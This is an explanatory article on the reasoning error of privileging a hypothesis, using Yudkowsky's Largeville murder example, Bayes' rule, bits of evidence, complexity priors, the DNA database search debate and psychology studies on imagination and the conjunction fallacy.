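# Privileging the Hypothesis: Why Imagining a Specific Scenario Does Not Make It More Probable

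## What does it mean to privilege a hypothesis?

People privilege a hypothesis when they single out one possible answer to a question for special attention, although nothing they know favours it over the many others. The name for this error of reasoning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009). Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning, could not recall seeing anyone describe the error and asked his readers to tell him if it already had an official name. The error is a topic in epistemology, the study of what people have good reason to believe, and can be stated precisely using elementary probability.

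His example is a murder in Largeville, a town of a million inhabitants. Someone has stabbed the victim to death in an alley, and the police have no fingerprints or witnesses. One detective admits that they have no particular evidence against anyone, then proposes that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane, because he could have done it. But so could any of the other 999,999 inhabitants, and the detective has given no reason to start with Mortimer.

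Yudkowsky would accept an informant's hearsay as a reason to consider Mortimer, even if a judge would exclude it. He objects to picking Mortimer's name with no evidence, even if the detective never says that Mortimer did it and only asks colleagues to spend time wondering whether he did. The definition in *Privileging The Hypothesis*, a short reference entry by Yudkowsky and Nesov, requires the evidence that justifies the special attention to be in hand already, so the detective can't excuse the choice by hoping to find something against Mortimer later.

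Unearned attention and the unearned belief that tends to follow it are separate faults, and the first can occur without the second. In the discussion under *Privileging the Hypothesis*, one reader imagined a perfectly rational investigator who picks inhabitants at random, or works through all of them in turn, and never thinks the current candidate more likely than the others. This investigator might waste a lot of time but would not form a false belief as a result.

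Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses that term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or "a hypothesis in hand", and people can have a hypothesis in hand for no good reason. The blog post *The Butler Did It, of Course!* describes an experiment in which the psychologists O'Brien and Ellsworth had people read a police file and name their suspect halfway through. A stronger suspect emerged in the second half, but the readers still tended to suspect the first one. The first suspect was the obvious one at the halfway point, so the readers had some reason for their choice. The experiment is therefore evidence that people tend to keep an early suspect, but only indirect evidence about a name picked at random. Yudkowsky estimates that when there are very many possible answers, attention without evidence is "more than halfway to belief without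 evidence".

### Bayes' rule and the brown-haired suspect

Deciding how strongly to suspect Mortimer requires a few standard terms. The hypothesis space is the full set of competing answers to a question, including those nobody has named. If one of Largeville's million inhabitants committed the murder, the space contains a million hypotheses. The prior probability, or prior, of a hypothesis is its probability before counting the evidence in question, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. With no clues, the hypothesis that any given inhabitant did it has a prior of one in a million. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by dividing the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

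Bayes' rule connects these quantities, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which compare two hypotheses with each other. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, Miss Scarlet is twice as likely as Professor Plum to have committed a murder, so the odds of Plum against Scarlet are 1 to 2. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A calculation from the MIT OpenCourseWare slides on probability illustrates the rule. One person in 15,000 has a certain condition. Certain eye features appear in 70% of people with the condition and 7% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 70/7, or 10. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 14,999 by 10 gives 10 to 14,999, or about 1 to 1,500. A person with these features is about ten times more likely to have the condition than a person picked at random, but still almost certainly doesn't have it.

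A likelihood ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates this with a child abuse case in which the prosecutor points out that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of non-abused children do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

The same check works on the detective's proposal, where the evidence is that the detective said "Mortimer". If the name came out of a hat, the detective was just as likely to say it whether Mortimer was innocent or guilty. The likelihood ratio is one, so the probability that Mortimer is guilty stays at one in a million. Stated exactly, the central claim is that making up a scenario changes what one is thinking about but supplies no evidence about the world. If an informant's tip had led the detective to the name, the ratio would be above one,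 because tips about guilty people are more common than tips about any given innocent person. The claim also doesn't lower Mortimer's probability. He was already in the hypothesis space, at one in a million, before anyone mentioned him.

Yudkowsky then adds some real evidence. Three detectives each suggest a personal enemy as the culprit: brown-haired Mortimer, black-haired Frederick, and blonde Helen. A witness says that the person leaving the scene had brown hair. The police announce that they now know Mortimer did it.

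Yudkowsky gives no figure for hair colour, so suppose that 40% of Largeville has brown hair and that the witness is right. The murderer is then one of 400,000 people. Mortimer is one of them, so the probability that he is the murderer rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 400,000, as it does for every other brown-haired person in the town. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The murderer is certain to have brown hair if Mortimer is guilty and has about a 40% chance of having it if somebody else is, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.5. This changes the odds from 1 to 999,999 to 1 to 399,999.

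The police reached certainty by treating three of the detectives' enemies as the only possible suspects. If the murderer has to be Mortimer, Frederick or Helen, brown hair settles the matter. But if anyone in town could be the murderer, clearing Frederick and Helen barely changes the probability that Mortimer did it. Had the police learned only that those two were innocent, his probability would have gone from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 999,998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, odds between competing hypotheses convert into a probability for each only when the hypotheses exclude one another and cover every possibility. The three suspects don't meet this condition because someone else in town could be the murderer.

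The encyclopedia also gives a more realistic case with the same arithmetic. In a town of 10,000 people, blood from a crime scene matches the defendant, and would match 5% of people by coincidence. About 500 people in the town would match, so the match raises the probability that the blood is the defendant's from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 500. If the investigators had first narrowed the suspects down to 100 people, the same match would raise it to about one in six. That earlier narrowing accounts for most of the difference between a weak case and a serious one, and investigators have to do it with evidence. The Largeville police instead narrowed a million people to three by asking detectives whom they hated. Yudkowsky calls the legitimate version of this work "locating the hypothesis". Counting evidence in bits (one bit doubles the odds of a hypothesis), he argues that this work is often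 the larger part of an inquiry.

Investigating Mortimer thoroughly could make up for the police's bad start only if their methods were extremely good. Another reader of the essay pointed out that, with enough possible answers, a positive result on any single one is more likely to be a false alarm than a discovery. Suppose the police have a test that always detects the murderer and wrongly implicates one innocent person in a hundred, and Mortimer tests positive. The likelihood ratio is 100, which is strong evidence by most standards, but the probability that Mortimer is the murderer is still only about 1 in 10,000. If the police tested the whole town, they would implicate about 10,000 innocent people along with the murderer.

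### Older names for nearby errors

Yudkowsky's readers suggested several existing names for the error. Some thought it was close to anchoring, or a special case of it. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to their starting value, even an arbitrary one. It may well help explain why Mortimer is hard to dismiss once someone has mentioned him, but privileging a hypothesis is a failure of justification rather than a psychological tendency. A detective immune to anchoring, who kept Mortimer's probability at one in a million, would still have had no reason to send officers to Ordinary Lane rather than to any other address.

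Another reader mistakenly said that the error "is known as the Prosecutor's fallacy". The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. In the blood case, someone who commits it hears that 5% of unrelated people would match and concludes that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) recommends that expert witnesses report likelihood ratios rather than the probability of the conclusion, which removes the temptation to confuse the two probabilities.

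A famous instance is the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician testified that a random couple had a 1 in 12 million chance of sharing the robbers' conspicuous features, and the jury convicted. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the calculation had assumed without justification that the features were independent. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that the couple were innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that if the prior probability of their guilt had been 1 in 6 million, the match would have raised it to about 0.7.

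The Collinses did match a description, so the jury misread real evidence, whereas the detective who first proposes Mortimer has none. The two errors also lead to different wrong answers once the witness appears. Someone committing the prosecutor's fallacy in Largeville would reason that because 40% of innocent people have brown hair, Mortimer is 60% likely to be guilty. The police in Yudkowsky's story put the probability at 100%. Both errors neglect the prior, which is presumably why the reader took them for the same thing.

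The argument from ignorance is closer to privileging the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines its modern form as inferring that something is true because there is no evidence against it. John Locke, who introduced the term in 1690, used it for a debater's demand that an opponent either accept the proof offered or produce a better one. Locke replied, in a passage quoted in CNRS's *Argument From Ignorance*, that this does not show another man to be right "because I know not a better". Yudkowsky lists endlessly telling others that they "can't disprove" a privileged hypothesis among the ways people keep it alive. But an argument from ignorance ends in a conclusion, and the Largeville detective has only asked for Mortimer to be considered as a suspect.

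The best historical match for the brown-hair story, which the readers did not propose, is the fallacy of "imperfect enumeration", the error of overlooking an alternative. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole described it in their 1662 logic textbook, which became known as the Port-Royal Logic. The police overlooked 999,997 alternatives. But the fallacy covers only the last step, where the police treat their list as complete, and not how Mortimer got onto the list.

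### From "we are unsure" to "so perhaps this"

People who privilege a hypothesis usually start from a real uncertainty and suggest that their favoured hypothesis might resolve it, rather than openly picking one at random. Yudkowsky's main example is intelligent design, the view that an intelligent designer is responsible for features of living things. An advocate finds a point on which evolutionary biologists disagree, says that scientists don't know which theory is right, and concludes that maybe intelligent design is right.

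The school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, put a version of this into policy in October 2004. It resolved by six votes to three that students would learn of "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and of other theories "including, but not limited to, intelligent design", according to the US District Court's opinion in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005). The resolution left the list of alternatives open but named only intelligent design.

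Yudkowsky objects that the biologists are uncertain about which naturalistic account of evolution is correct. That uncertainty gives no reason to expect the answer to lie outside naturalistic accounts, let alone to settle on one particular designer. He makes the same complaint about theists who fill gaps in science with Jehovah rather than Allah or countless other gods. Much more contentiously, he also makes it about physicists who still take single-world interpretations of quantum mechanics seriously.

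Suppose, for illustration, that a biologist gives the leading theory of how some trait evolved a probability of 80%, all other naturalistic theories together 19.9%, and everything else 0.1%. Then someone finds a fossil that is four times as probable under any of the alternatives as under the leading theory. By Bayes' rule, the leading theory drops to 50%, the other naturalistic theories rise to 49.75%, and everything else rises to 0.25%. The biologist should now be much less sure of the leading theory, but nearly all of the probability it lost has gone to other naturalistic theories. Everything else has gained a little, as Yudkowsky allows that it might, but its 0.25% is divided among intelligent design and every other unorthodox idea.

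The result would be different if the fossil were far more probable given a designer than given any naturalistic rival. An advocate who argued for that would be offering evidence for design in particular, and biologists could examine the likelihood ratio. A gap that every alternative explains equally well does not favour design over the others.

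## How much evidence does it take to single out one hypothesis?

Evidence can favour one hypothesis over its rivals and still be far too weak to single it out. The witness in Largeville multiplied Mortimer's odds by about 2.5, but those odds started at 1 to 999,999. How strong the evidence must be depends on how many alternatives it has to rule out, and the two are easiest to compare in bits.

### Counting in bits

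Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so three bits multiply them by 8, and n bits multiply them by 2ⁿ. The number of bits in a piece of evidence is therefore the base-2 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The report of brown hair provided about 1.3 bits.

Ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024, and twenty bits multiply them by 1,048,576. If Mortimer's odds start at 1 to 999,999, twenty bits would raise them to slightly better than even, so it takes about twenty bits to locate one person in a million. Twenty yes-or-no questions would be enough if each answer halved the list of suspects. The police would need almost seven more bits to be 99% sure.

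Bits from separate pieces of evidence add up only if the pieces are independent. A second witness who just repeats what the first one said adds nothing.

Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (2007) applies this to a lottery with about 131 million possible combinations. A player has some black boxes, each of which always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so each beep supplies two bits of evidence. Suppose the player tries combinations until one makes ten boxes beep. Well over a hundred losing combinations would pass the same test, even though each has only about a one in a million chance of doing so, so the player would be wrong to feel sure of having won. The player needs 14 boxes to beep, or 28 bits, to reach odds of 2 to 1 in favor of having won.

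In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky uses the example of a diamond hidden in one of a billion boxes. Each detector provides one bit of evidence because it always beeps at the diamond and also beeps at half of the empty boxes. The table shows how the search progresses as this evidence accumulates.

| Bits of evidence | Empty boxes that still pass, on average | Chance that a box which passes holds the diamond |
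|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 10 | about 977,000 | 1 in 977,000 |
| 20 | about 954 | 1 in 955 |
| 27 | about 7.5 | 12% |
| 30 | about 0.9 | 52% |
| 31 | about 0.5 | 68% |

After 27 bits of evidence, the searcher has a shortlist of eight or nine boxes, close to Yudkowsky's round figure of ten. Four more bits give the searcher a better than even chance of picking the right one. So producing the shortlist takes 27 of the 31 bits, or 87% of the evidence.

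This is why a careful final comparison can't make up for an arbitrary shortlist. If someone picks ten boxes at random, the chance that the diamond is in one of them is 1 in 100 million. However carefully they compare those ten, the box they choose will almost certainly be empty.

People often get twenty or thirty bits of evidence in a moment. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best about 1 to a million. After hearing him say it, the other person would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that this is the name on his driving licence. That is a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. The words are strong evidence because people with other names almost never say them when asked who they are. The Largeville detective was just as likely to name Mortimer whether or not he was guilty,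 so naming him was no evidence of guilt. Marcello Herreshoff commented on the post that such large ratios occur mostly where they make an improbable hypothesis worth considering in the first place, which fits the arithmetic of the boxes.

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky goes further and defends Einstein's confidence in general relativity. When astronomers set out to test the theory during a solar eclipse in 1919, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations disagreed with it. Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that if there were a hundred million candidate theories, Einstein needed about 27 bits of evidence just to pick out the right equations. It would be an odd coincidence if he had exactly enough evidence to think of the theory and no more, so he probably already had good reason to be confident.

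This argument works backwards from the fact that Einstein was right. A physicist who writes down the wrong equations may find them just as compelling without having had the 27 bits of evidence. So when a theory catches someone's attention, even an expert's, that doesn't show they had enough evidence to single it out, and other people still have to ask what the evidence was.

### What each detail costs

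The number of rivals grows quickly when a hypothesis has several parts, because each part could have been different. The conjunction rule states the consequence for probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The inequality holds because P(B given A) can't be more than 1. For a longer story, we multiply by the probability of each new step, assuming all the earlier steps are true.

Suppose a painting has disappeared from a museum, and someone proposes the following account. The probabilities are invented, and generous.

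| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the painting | 90% | 90% |
| The thief had help from inside the museum | 80% | 72% |
| The helper was a night guard | 70% | 50% |
| A private collector had ordered the theft | 80% | 40% |
| The painting is now abroad | 75% | 30% |

The whole story is probably false, even though each step is likely given the earlier ones. Since no single step is weak, a listener wouldn't notice a flaw in any of them.

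Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007) recommends treating every detail as a burden that someone has to justify. He suggests adding up improbabilities in bits. If a claim has a probability of 1 in 16 (four bits) and an added detail has a probability of 1 in 2 (one bit), the combination has a probability of 1 in 32 (five bits). People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a combination as more probable than one of its parts.

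Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, though it can seem to when the detail explains the rest. Suppose that 10% of museum guards are badly in debt. A guard in debt has a 20% chance of helping a thief who asks, and any other guard has a 2% chance. The probability that a particular guard is in debt and helps is 10% × 20%, or 2%. The probability that the guard helps for any reason is 3.8%, because it also includes the 1.8% chance that the guard helps without being in debt. The story with the motive is more coherent and explains more, but it is only about half as probable as the claim that the guard helped. Coherence makes a detail more likely given the rest of the story, so adding it lowers the story's probability less, but at best the probability stays the same.

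Evidence for one part of a story also gives only limited support to the whole. Yudkowsky describes talking to someone captivated by a theory that universes reproduce through black holes, which advanced civilisations manufacture because universes have evolved to make them do so. He pointed out that universes are more likely to reproduce for any reason at all than for that particular one. In his view, evidence that universes reproduce does not support the whole theory. Strictly speaking, it can raise the theory's probability, but only up to a limit. Even if someone proved that universes reproduce, the theory would be no more probable than its remaining details given that fact. Similarly, proof that someone stole the painting would raise the museum story's probability only from 30% to about 34%.

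The conjunction rule applies when a story is compared with a shorter version of itself, so a detailed account can still be more probable than a different, briefer one. A signed confession with forty details may be far more credible than the theory "the butler did it", because the confession is evidence for those details. Details are a problem when the storyteller supplies them without evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a futurist describing a nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement, and asks how the futurist knows that it will be China. *Privileging the Hypothesis* goes further and argues that each part of a complicated proposal needs its own reason before anyone spends time on it, let alone believes it.

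### Giving longer hypotheses less weight

Every inhabitant of a town can reasonably be given the same prior. This does not work when there are infinitely many possible answers, as there are for the laws of physics, because any equal prior above zero would make the total exceed 1. Some hypotheses must therefore get higher priors than others, and a complexity prior gives higher ones to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

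The best-known version goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. We choose a programming language and write each hypothesis as a program that generates its predictions. If the shortest such program is K bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior weight of order 2⁻ᴷ. The number 2⁻ᴷ is the chance of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit, since each toss has a ½ chance of giving the right bit. The weights add up to no more than 1 as long as no complete program is the beginning of another. We say "of order" because longer programs can express the same hypothesis and add a little to its weight.

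Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior probability, and one bit of evidence makes up for it. If one theory takes 100 bits to describe and another takes 120, the shorter theory starts out about a million times as probable, and the longer one needs 20 bits of evidence to become equally probable. This is the idea behind Yudkowsky's remark in *Einstein's Arrogance* that the amount of evidence needed to locate a hypothesis roughly equals its complexity.

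The relevant length is that of the program, which can be very different from the length of an English sentence. "A ghost moved the vase" is short because English speakers already know what a ghost is. A program would have to specify a mind with memories and intentions, and a way for that mind to move a vase.

A complexity prior is a choice, while the conjunction rule follows from the axioms of probability. The two are compatible because a vague claim such as "someone stole the painting" has the combined probability of all the specific hypotheses in which it is true. A more detailed version of the claim still can't be more probable.

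The choice of programming language also affects the result. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with the help of a translation program. If the translator is c bits long, switching languages lengthens a hypothesis's shortest description by at most c bits. Enough data will outweigh this fixed difference, but with little data it can decide the answer. A translator of only 20 bits could change the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of about a million. The choice of language could matter a great deal for disputed ideas such as the claim that simulators would dominate the prior. Someone could even design a language in which a single symbol means "Mortimer did it", which would privilege that hypothesis before the inquiry began, even if all the later calculations were correct. Defenders of complexity priors fairly reply that nobody would choose such a language without wanting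 a particular result, but there is no agreed way to pick out the one right language.

It is also impossible, in general, to calculate K exactly. Finding a program that works establishes only an upper limit, because a shorter one might exist. Running all the shorter programs can't generally rule that out, because some run for a very long time and no general method can tell which will eventually stop.

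A short proof shows that no program can calculate the complexity of every string of symbols. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to go through all possible strings and print the first one with a complexity of more than a billion bits. The second program would need to contain only the first program, the number one billion and a few instructions, so unless the first program were enormous, the second would be much shorter than a billion bits. It would then be a short description of a string that has no description that short, which is a contradiction. If the first program were enormous, replacing a billion with a much larger number would produce the same contradiction while adding only a few bits to the second program.

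People who reason with complexity priors therefore have to estimate complexity roughly. An estimate based on the shortest known description can be too high but never too low, so a hypothesis may deserve more weight than it seems to until someone finds a shorter description.

### A suspect from a database

Police who search a DNA database are singling out one hypothesis from a real set of suspects. Suppose a culprit left DNA at a crime scene, any of 10 million people could be the culprit, and nothing else distinguishes them. The culprit would certainly match the DNA, and an innocent person has a 1 in a million chance of matching. Assume also that the laboratory makes no mistakes and that none of these people are related. The police search the profiles of 300,000 of them and find exactly one match.

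The search clears 299,999 people, leaving the person who matched and the 9.7 million whom the police have not tested. Before the match, the odds that this person was the culprit rather than someone untested were 1 to 9.7 million. The match has a likelihood ratio of a million, so the odds become 1 to 9.7, a probability of about 9%. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification*, give the general formula as 1/(1 + Np), where N is the number of other possible culprits and p is the chance that an innocent person matches. The match provides about 20 bits of evidence, and singling out one person against 9.7 million others takes about 23.

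A fairly small amount of extra information would change the answer. If people in the database were each ten times as likely to be the culprit as people outside it, perhaps because the police had recorded them for similar crimes, the probability would rise from 9% to about 51%. A more discriminating DNA test would raise it even more. Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, mentions match probabilities of one in a billion or lower. At one in a billion, the person matched by the same search would have a 99% chance of being the culprit.

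At that level, the simplifying assumptions matter more than the size of the population. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) describes a comparison of every profile in New Zealand's national database with every other. The 10,907 profiles formed about 59 million pairs, and the theory predicted roughly one match among unrelated people. The researchers found ten matches. Eight were pairs of twins or brothers, one was a man who had given a sample twice under different identities, and only one seemed to be a coincidence between unrelated people. The theory was about right for unrelated people, but it would understate the chance that a culprit's brother also matches.

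### Does searching weaken the match?

Statisticians agree on most of this arithmetic but have argued for decades about what to tell a court. The best-known advice comes from a 1996 report by the US National Research Council. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of that report, compares a database search to tossing 20 coins. Fair coins have about a one in a million chance of all landing heads on the first try, so that result gives reason to doubt that the coins are fair. But if someone repeats the experiment often enough, even fair coins will eventually produce 20 heads. The committee therefore recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles searched. In the example above, the court would hear 0.3 instead of one in a million.

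Pawitan explains the appeal of this advice with a card trick. It is impressive when a magician sets aside a card, a spectator then names the ten of diamonds, and the card turns out to be the ten of diamonds, but it would not be if the magician had searched the deck for the card after hearing its name.

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, had already criticized this kind of correction, which other scientists had proposed earlier. They argued that a search slightly strengthens the evidence against the person who matches, because it eliminates other suspects. In the example, the probability of guilt is 9.1% after testing one person at random and finding a match, and 9.3% after searching 300,000 profiles and finding a single match.

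Their most persuasive case is a database containing everyone on Earth. If exactly one person matched, that person would have to be the source of the DNA. But a match was certain to turn up, so on the other side's reasoning it would be worthless. They also pointed out that a defence lawyer could demand a database search after an ordinary match, then claim that finding no further matches had weakened the case. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, later applied the same reasoning to the 1996 report and called its analysis badly mistaken.

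According to *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003), the statistician Stockmarr also used likelihood ratios but reached the opposite conclusion from Balding and Donnelly. Their results could differ because the size of a likelihood ratio depends on which hypotheses it compares. Balding and Donnelly considered the hypothesis that this particular person was the source of the DNA, while the multiplied figure applies to the hypothesis that the source was someone in the database.

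Both questions lead to the same probability if each likelihood ratio is combined with the prior for its own hypothesis. For the particular person, the odds before the search were 1 to 9,999,999, and Balding and Donnelly's likelihood ratio is about 1.03 million, which gives odds of 1 to 9.7. For the database as a whole, the odds before the search were 300,000 to 9.7 million, and the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3, which also gives 1 to 9.7. Since only one person in the database matched, the two hypotheses are now either both true or both false.

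Pawitan thinks neither side is completely right. He objects that Balding and Donnelly's approach gives a match its full weight as evidence even in a database of newborn babies, where any match must be a coincidence. But a newborn's prior odds of guilt are zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them.

Balding and Donnelly have the better argument about the strength of the match, but the concern behind the 1996 advice is reasonable. As they acknowledge, there may be little or no other evidence against a suspect found by a search, so the overall case can be much weaker even though the DNA evidence is not. Jurors who hear only "one in a million" may think guilt is nearly certain, when in the example it is about 9% likely. If they hear only "0.3", they may dismiss evidence that has multiplied the odds of one person's guilt by a million.

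The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a real case with similar numbers, in which a search of 338,000 profiles identified John Puckett as the only match for traces from a 1972 rape. The prosecution's expert put the frequency of his profile at 1 in 1.1 million. The defence's expert multiplied the two figures and got roughly one in three. Kaye reports that most journal articles now reject, on mathematical grounds, any need for such a correction, although statisticians still disagree about which figures to present. The main US court rulings have allowed juries to hear the uncorrected figure.

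## Why does a scenario feel likelier once someone has imagined it?

Imagining an event is not evidence that it will happen, but it often makes people more confident that it will. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory then gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

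Carroll also asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that was a recent champion. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match. Imagining a good season had no such effect on their predictions of the team's record, so even in this early work the result depended on the question.

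Earlier studies had found that explaining how an event might happen makes it seem more likely. In both of Carroll's experiments, some students had to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding in 1982 to events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also asked some homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and gave others only information about it. Those who imagined it were more likely to subscribe later. This shows that imagining can change behaviour, but it is weak evidence that it changes probability judgements, because picturing an enjoyable evening could make someone want cable television without changing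 how likely they thought they were to buy it.

### Ease of imagining and the focal hypothesis

Carroll's explanation was availability, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. People who use it judge how common or likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. *The Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on how people judge probabilities, gives the standard example, in which people wrongly think that more words begin with "k" than have "k" as their third letter because words are easier to recall by their first letter. The shortcut often works, since common things are usually easier to recall. But imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily without making it more likely.

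If being easy to imagine makes a scenario seem likelier, struggling to imagine it should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found this effect in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. Imagining a disease made people think they were more likely to catch it when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as a headache, and less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Something similar happens with memory. People asked to recall many of their own risky habits find this difficult, and judge their risk to be lower than people asked to recall only a few do.

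*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews the experiments and proposes a different explanation. To imagine or explain the focal hypothesis, the one they have been asked or led to think about, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. In Koehler's view, this changes how they frame the problem, how they weigh the evidence, and what further information they look for, so they give less consideration to other plausible answers.

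Suppose the Largeville detectives spend an afternoon assuming that Mortimer Snodgrass is the murderer. They notice that he lives near the alley and has no alibi, which fits their assumption. They then look into his finances and nobody else's. They never compare him with the other inhabitants, thousands of whom may live as near and have no alibi either. By evening he seems a much better suspect, although most of what they have learned would also be true of many innocent people.

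Both explanations can account for most of the results. Availability predicts the disease finding directly. Koehler's account can also explain it if people who can't picture having a disease take this as a sign that it doesn't fit them. The two explanations are easier to tell apart when participants don't have to imagine anything.

In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) showed 30 Hebrew-speaking undergraduates 45 pairs of words. For each pair, they asked what percentage of people would say the second word if they heard the first and had to reply with whatever came to mind. The students' average estimate was 49.6%, while the true average, based on norms from earlier research, was 9.4%. Every student's average was too high.

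The size of the error depended on whether the words went together. When nobody in the norms had given the second word as a reply, the students estimated about 8%. When about 4% of people had given it, the students estimated about 62%. So mentioning an answer made it seem likely only when it fitted the first word. Koriat and colleagues think the answer draws attention to the features of the first word that agree with it. In English, someone asked whether people would reply to "bark" with "dog" thinks of a noise, and someone asked about "tree" thinks of wood. Each reply seems natural, and the two hardly seem to compete.

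Koriat and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is close to Koehler's. It also suggests that the bias is hard to remove. They cite work by Hirt and Markman in which people made less biased judgments after explaining an alternative outcome, but in their own experiments, getting people to consider alternatives did little to reduce the overestimates.

### Newer studies of imagining

More recent experiments have given mixed results. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine pleasant, unpleasant and neutral future encounters built from random combinations of people, places and objects they knew. The students imagined half of the encounters once and the other half four times, then rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5 the same day.

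Imagining an encounter four times instead of once raised the average plausibility rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant encounters and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones. Neutral encounters went from 2.66 to 2.79, a difference small enough to be chance. Students found the emotional encounters less plausible than the neutral ones after one imagining, but about equally plausible after four. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in ease, detail and emotional arousal. Arousal had the strongest correlation, at 0.59, which suggests that ease of imagining may not be the whole explanation, although a correlation among 30 people can't establish the cause.

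The study that comes closest to testing whether imagining a threat makes it feel likelier found no effect. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, recruited 277 people in Norway and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. One group vividly imagined sitting in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and hearing explosions and shooting nearby. A second group imagined that this had happened on a past holiday, a third thought about terrorism in general terms, and a fourth did no exercise. Participants then rated the risk of six kinds of terrorist attack from 1 to 7.

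The people who imagined the future attack gave an average rating of 2.67, those who did no exercise gave 2.64, and those who thought about terrorism in general gave 3.05. These differences were not statistically significant. The exercise seems to have worked as intended, because those who imagined the attack reported much more vivid thoughts than those who thought about terrorism in general. Bø and Wolff suggest that news coverage may already have made terrorism so easy to picture that the exercise added little.

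They tested that suggestion with climate change in *I Can See Clearly Now* (2020). The 170 participants either imagined personal episodes, such as driving on flooded roads, or thought about floods and extreme temperatures in general. Perceived risk was again about the same in both groups. This is limited evidence about probability, because participants rated how risky it would be if they experienced more floods, which assumes that the floods happen. In a pilot survey of tourists, who rated likelihood separately, events that were easier to imagine seemed more likely, with a correlation of 0.44. But people may also find an event easy to imagine because they already think it likely.

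The evidence that imagining affects beliefs about the past is better. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, covers experiments in which people imagined childhood events they had mostly rated as unlikely to have happened to them. Imagining significantly increased average belief in 11 of 17 valid tests, although only a minority of participants changed their ratings.

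Together, these studies suggest that the effect is real, but it appears in only some experiments, and nobody can yet say with confidence which scenarios will produce it.

### Linda and the forecasters

A scenario can also seem more likely because it contains more detail, although by the conjunction rule extra detail cannot raise its probability. Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known experiments on this in 1983. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked several statements about her by probability.

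According to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, 85% of participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". When people instead rated each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, 82% still made the error of rating the longer statement higher. The average ratings were 5.6 for the longer statement and 3.5 for the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, meaning that people judge how well a description matches their idea of Linda, and the word "feminist" improves the match.

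Availability can produce the same error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but people gave higher estimates for the "ing" words, which are easier to think of.

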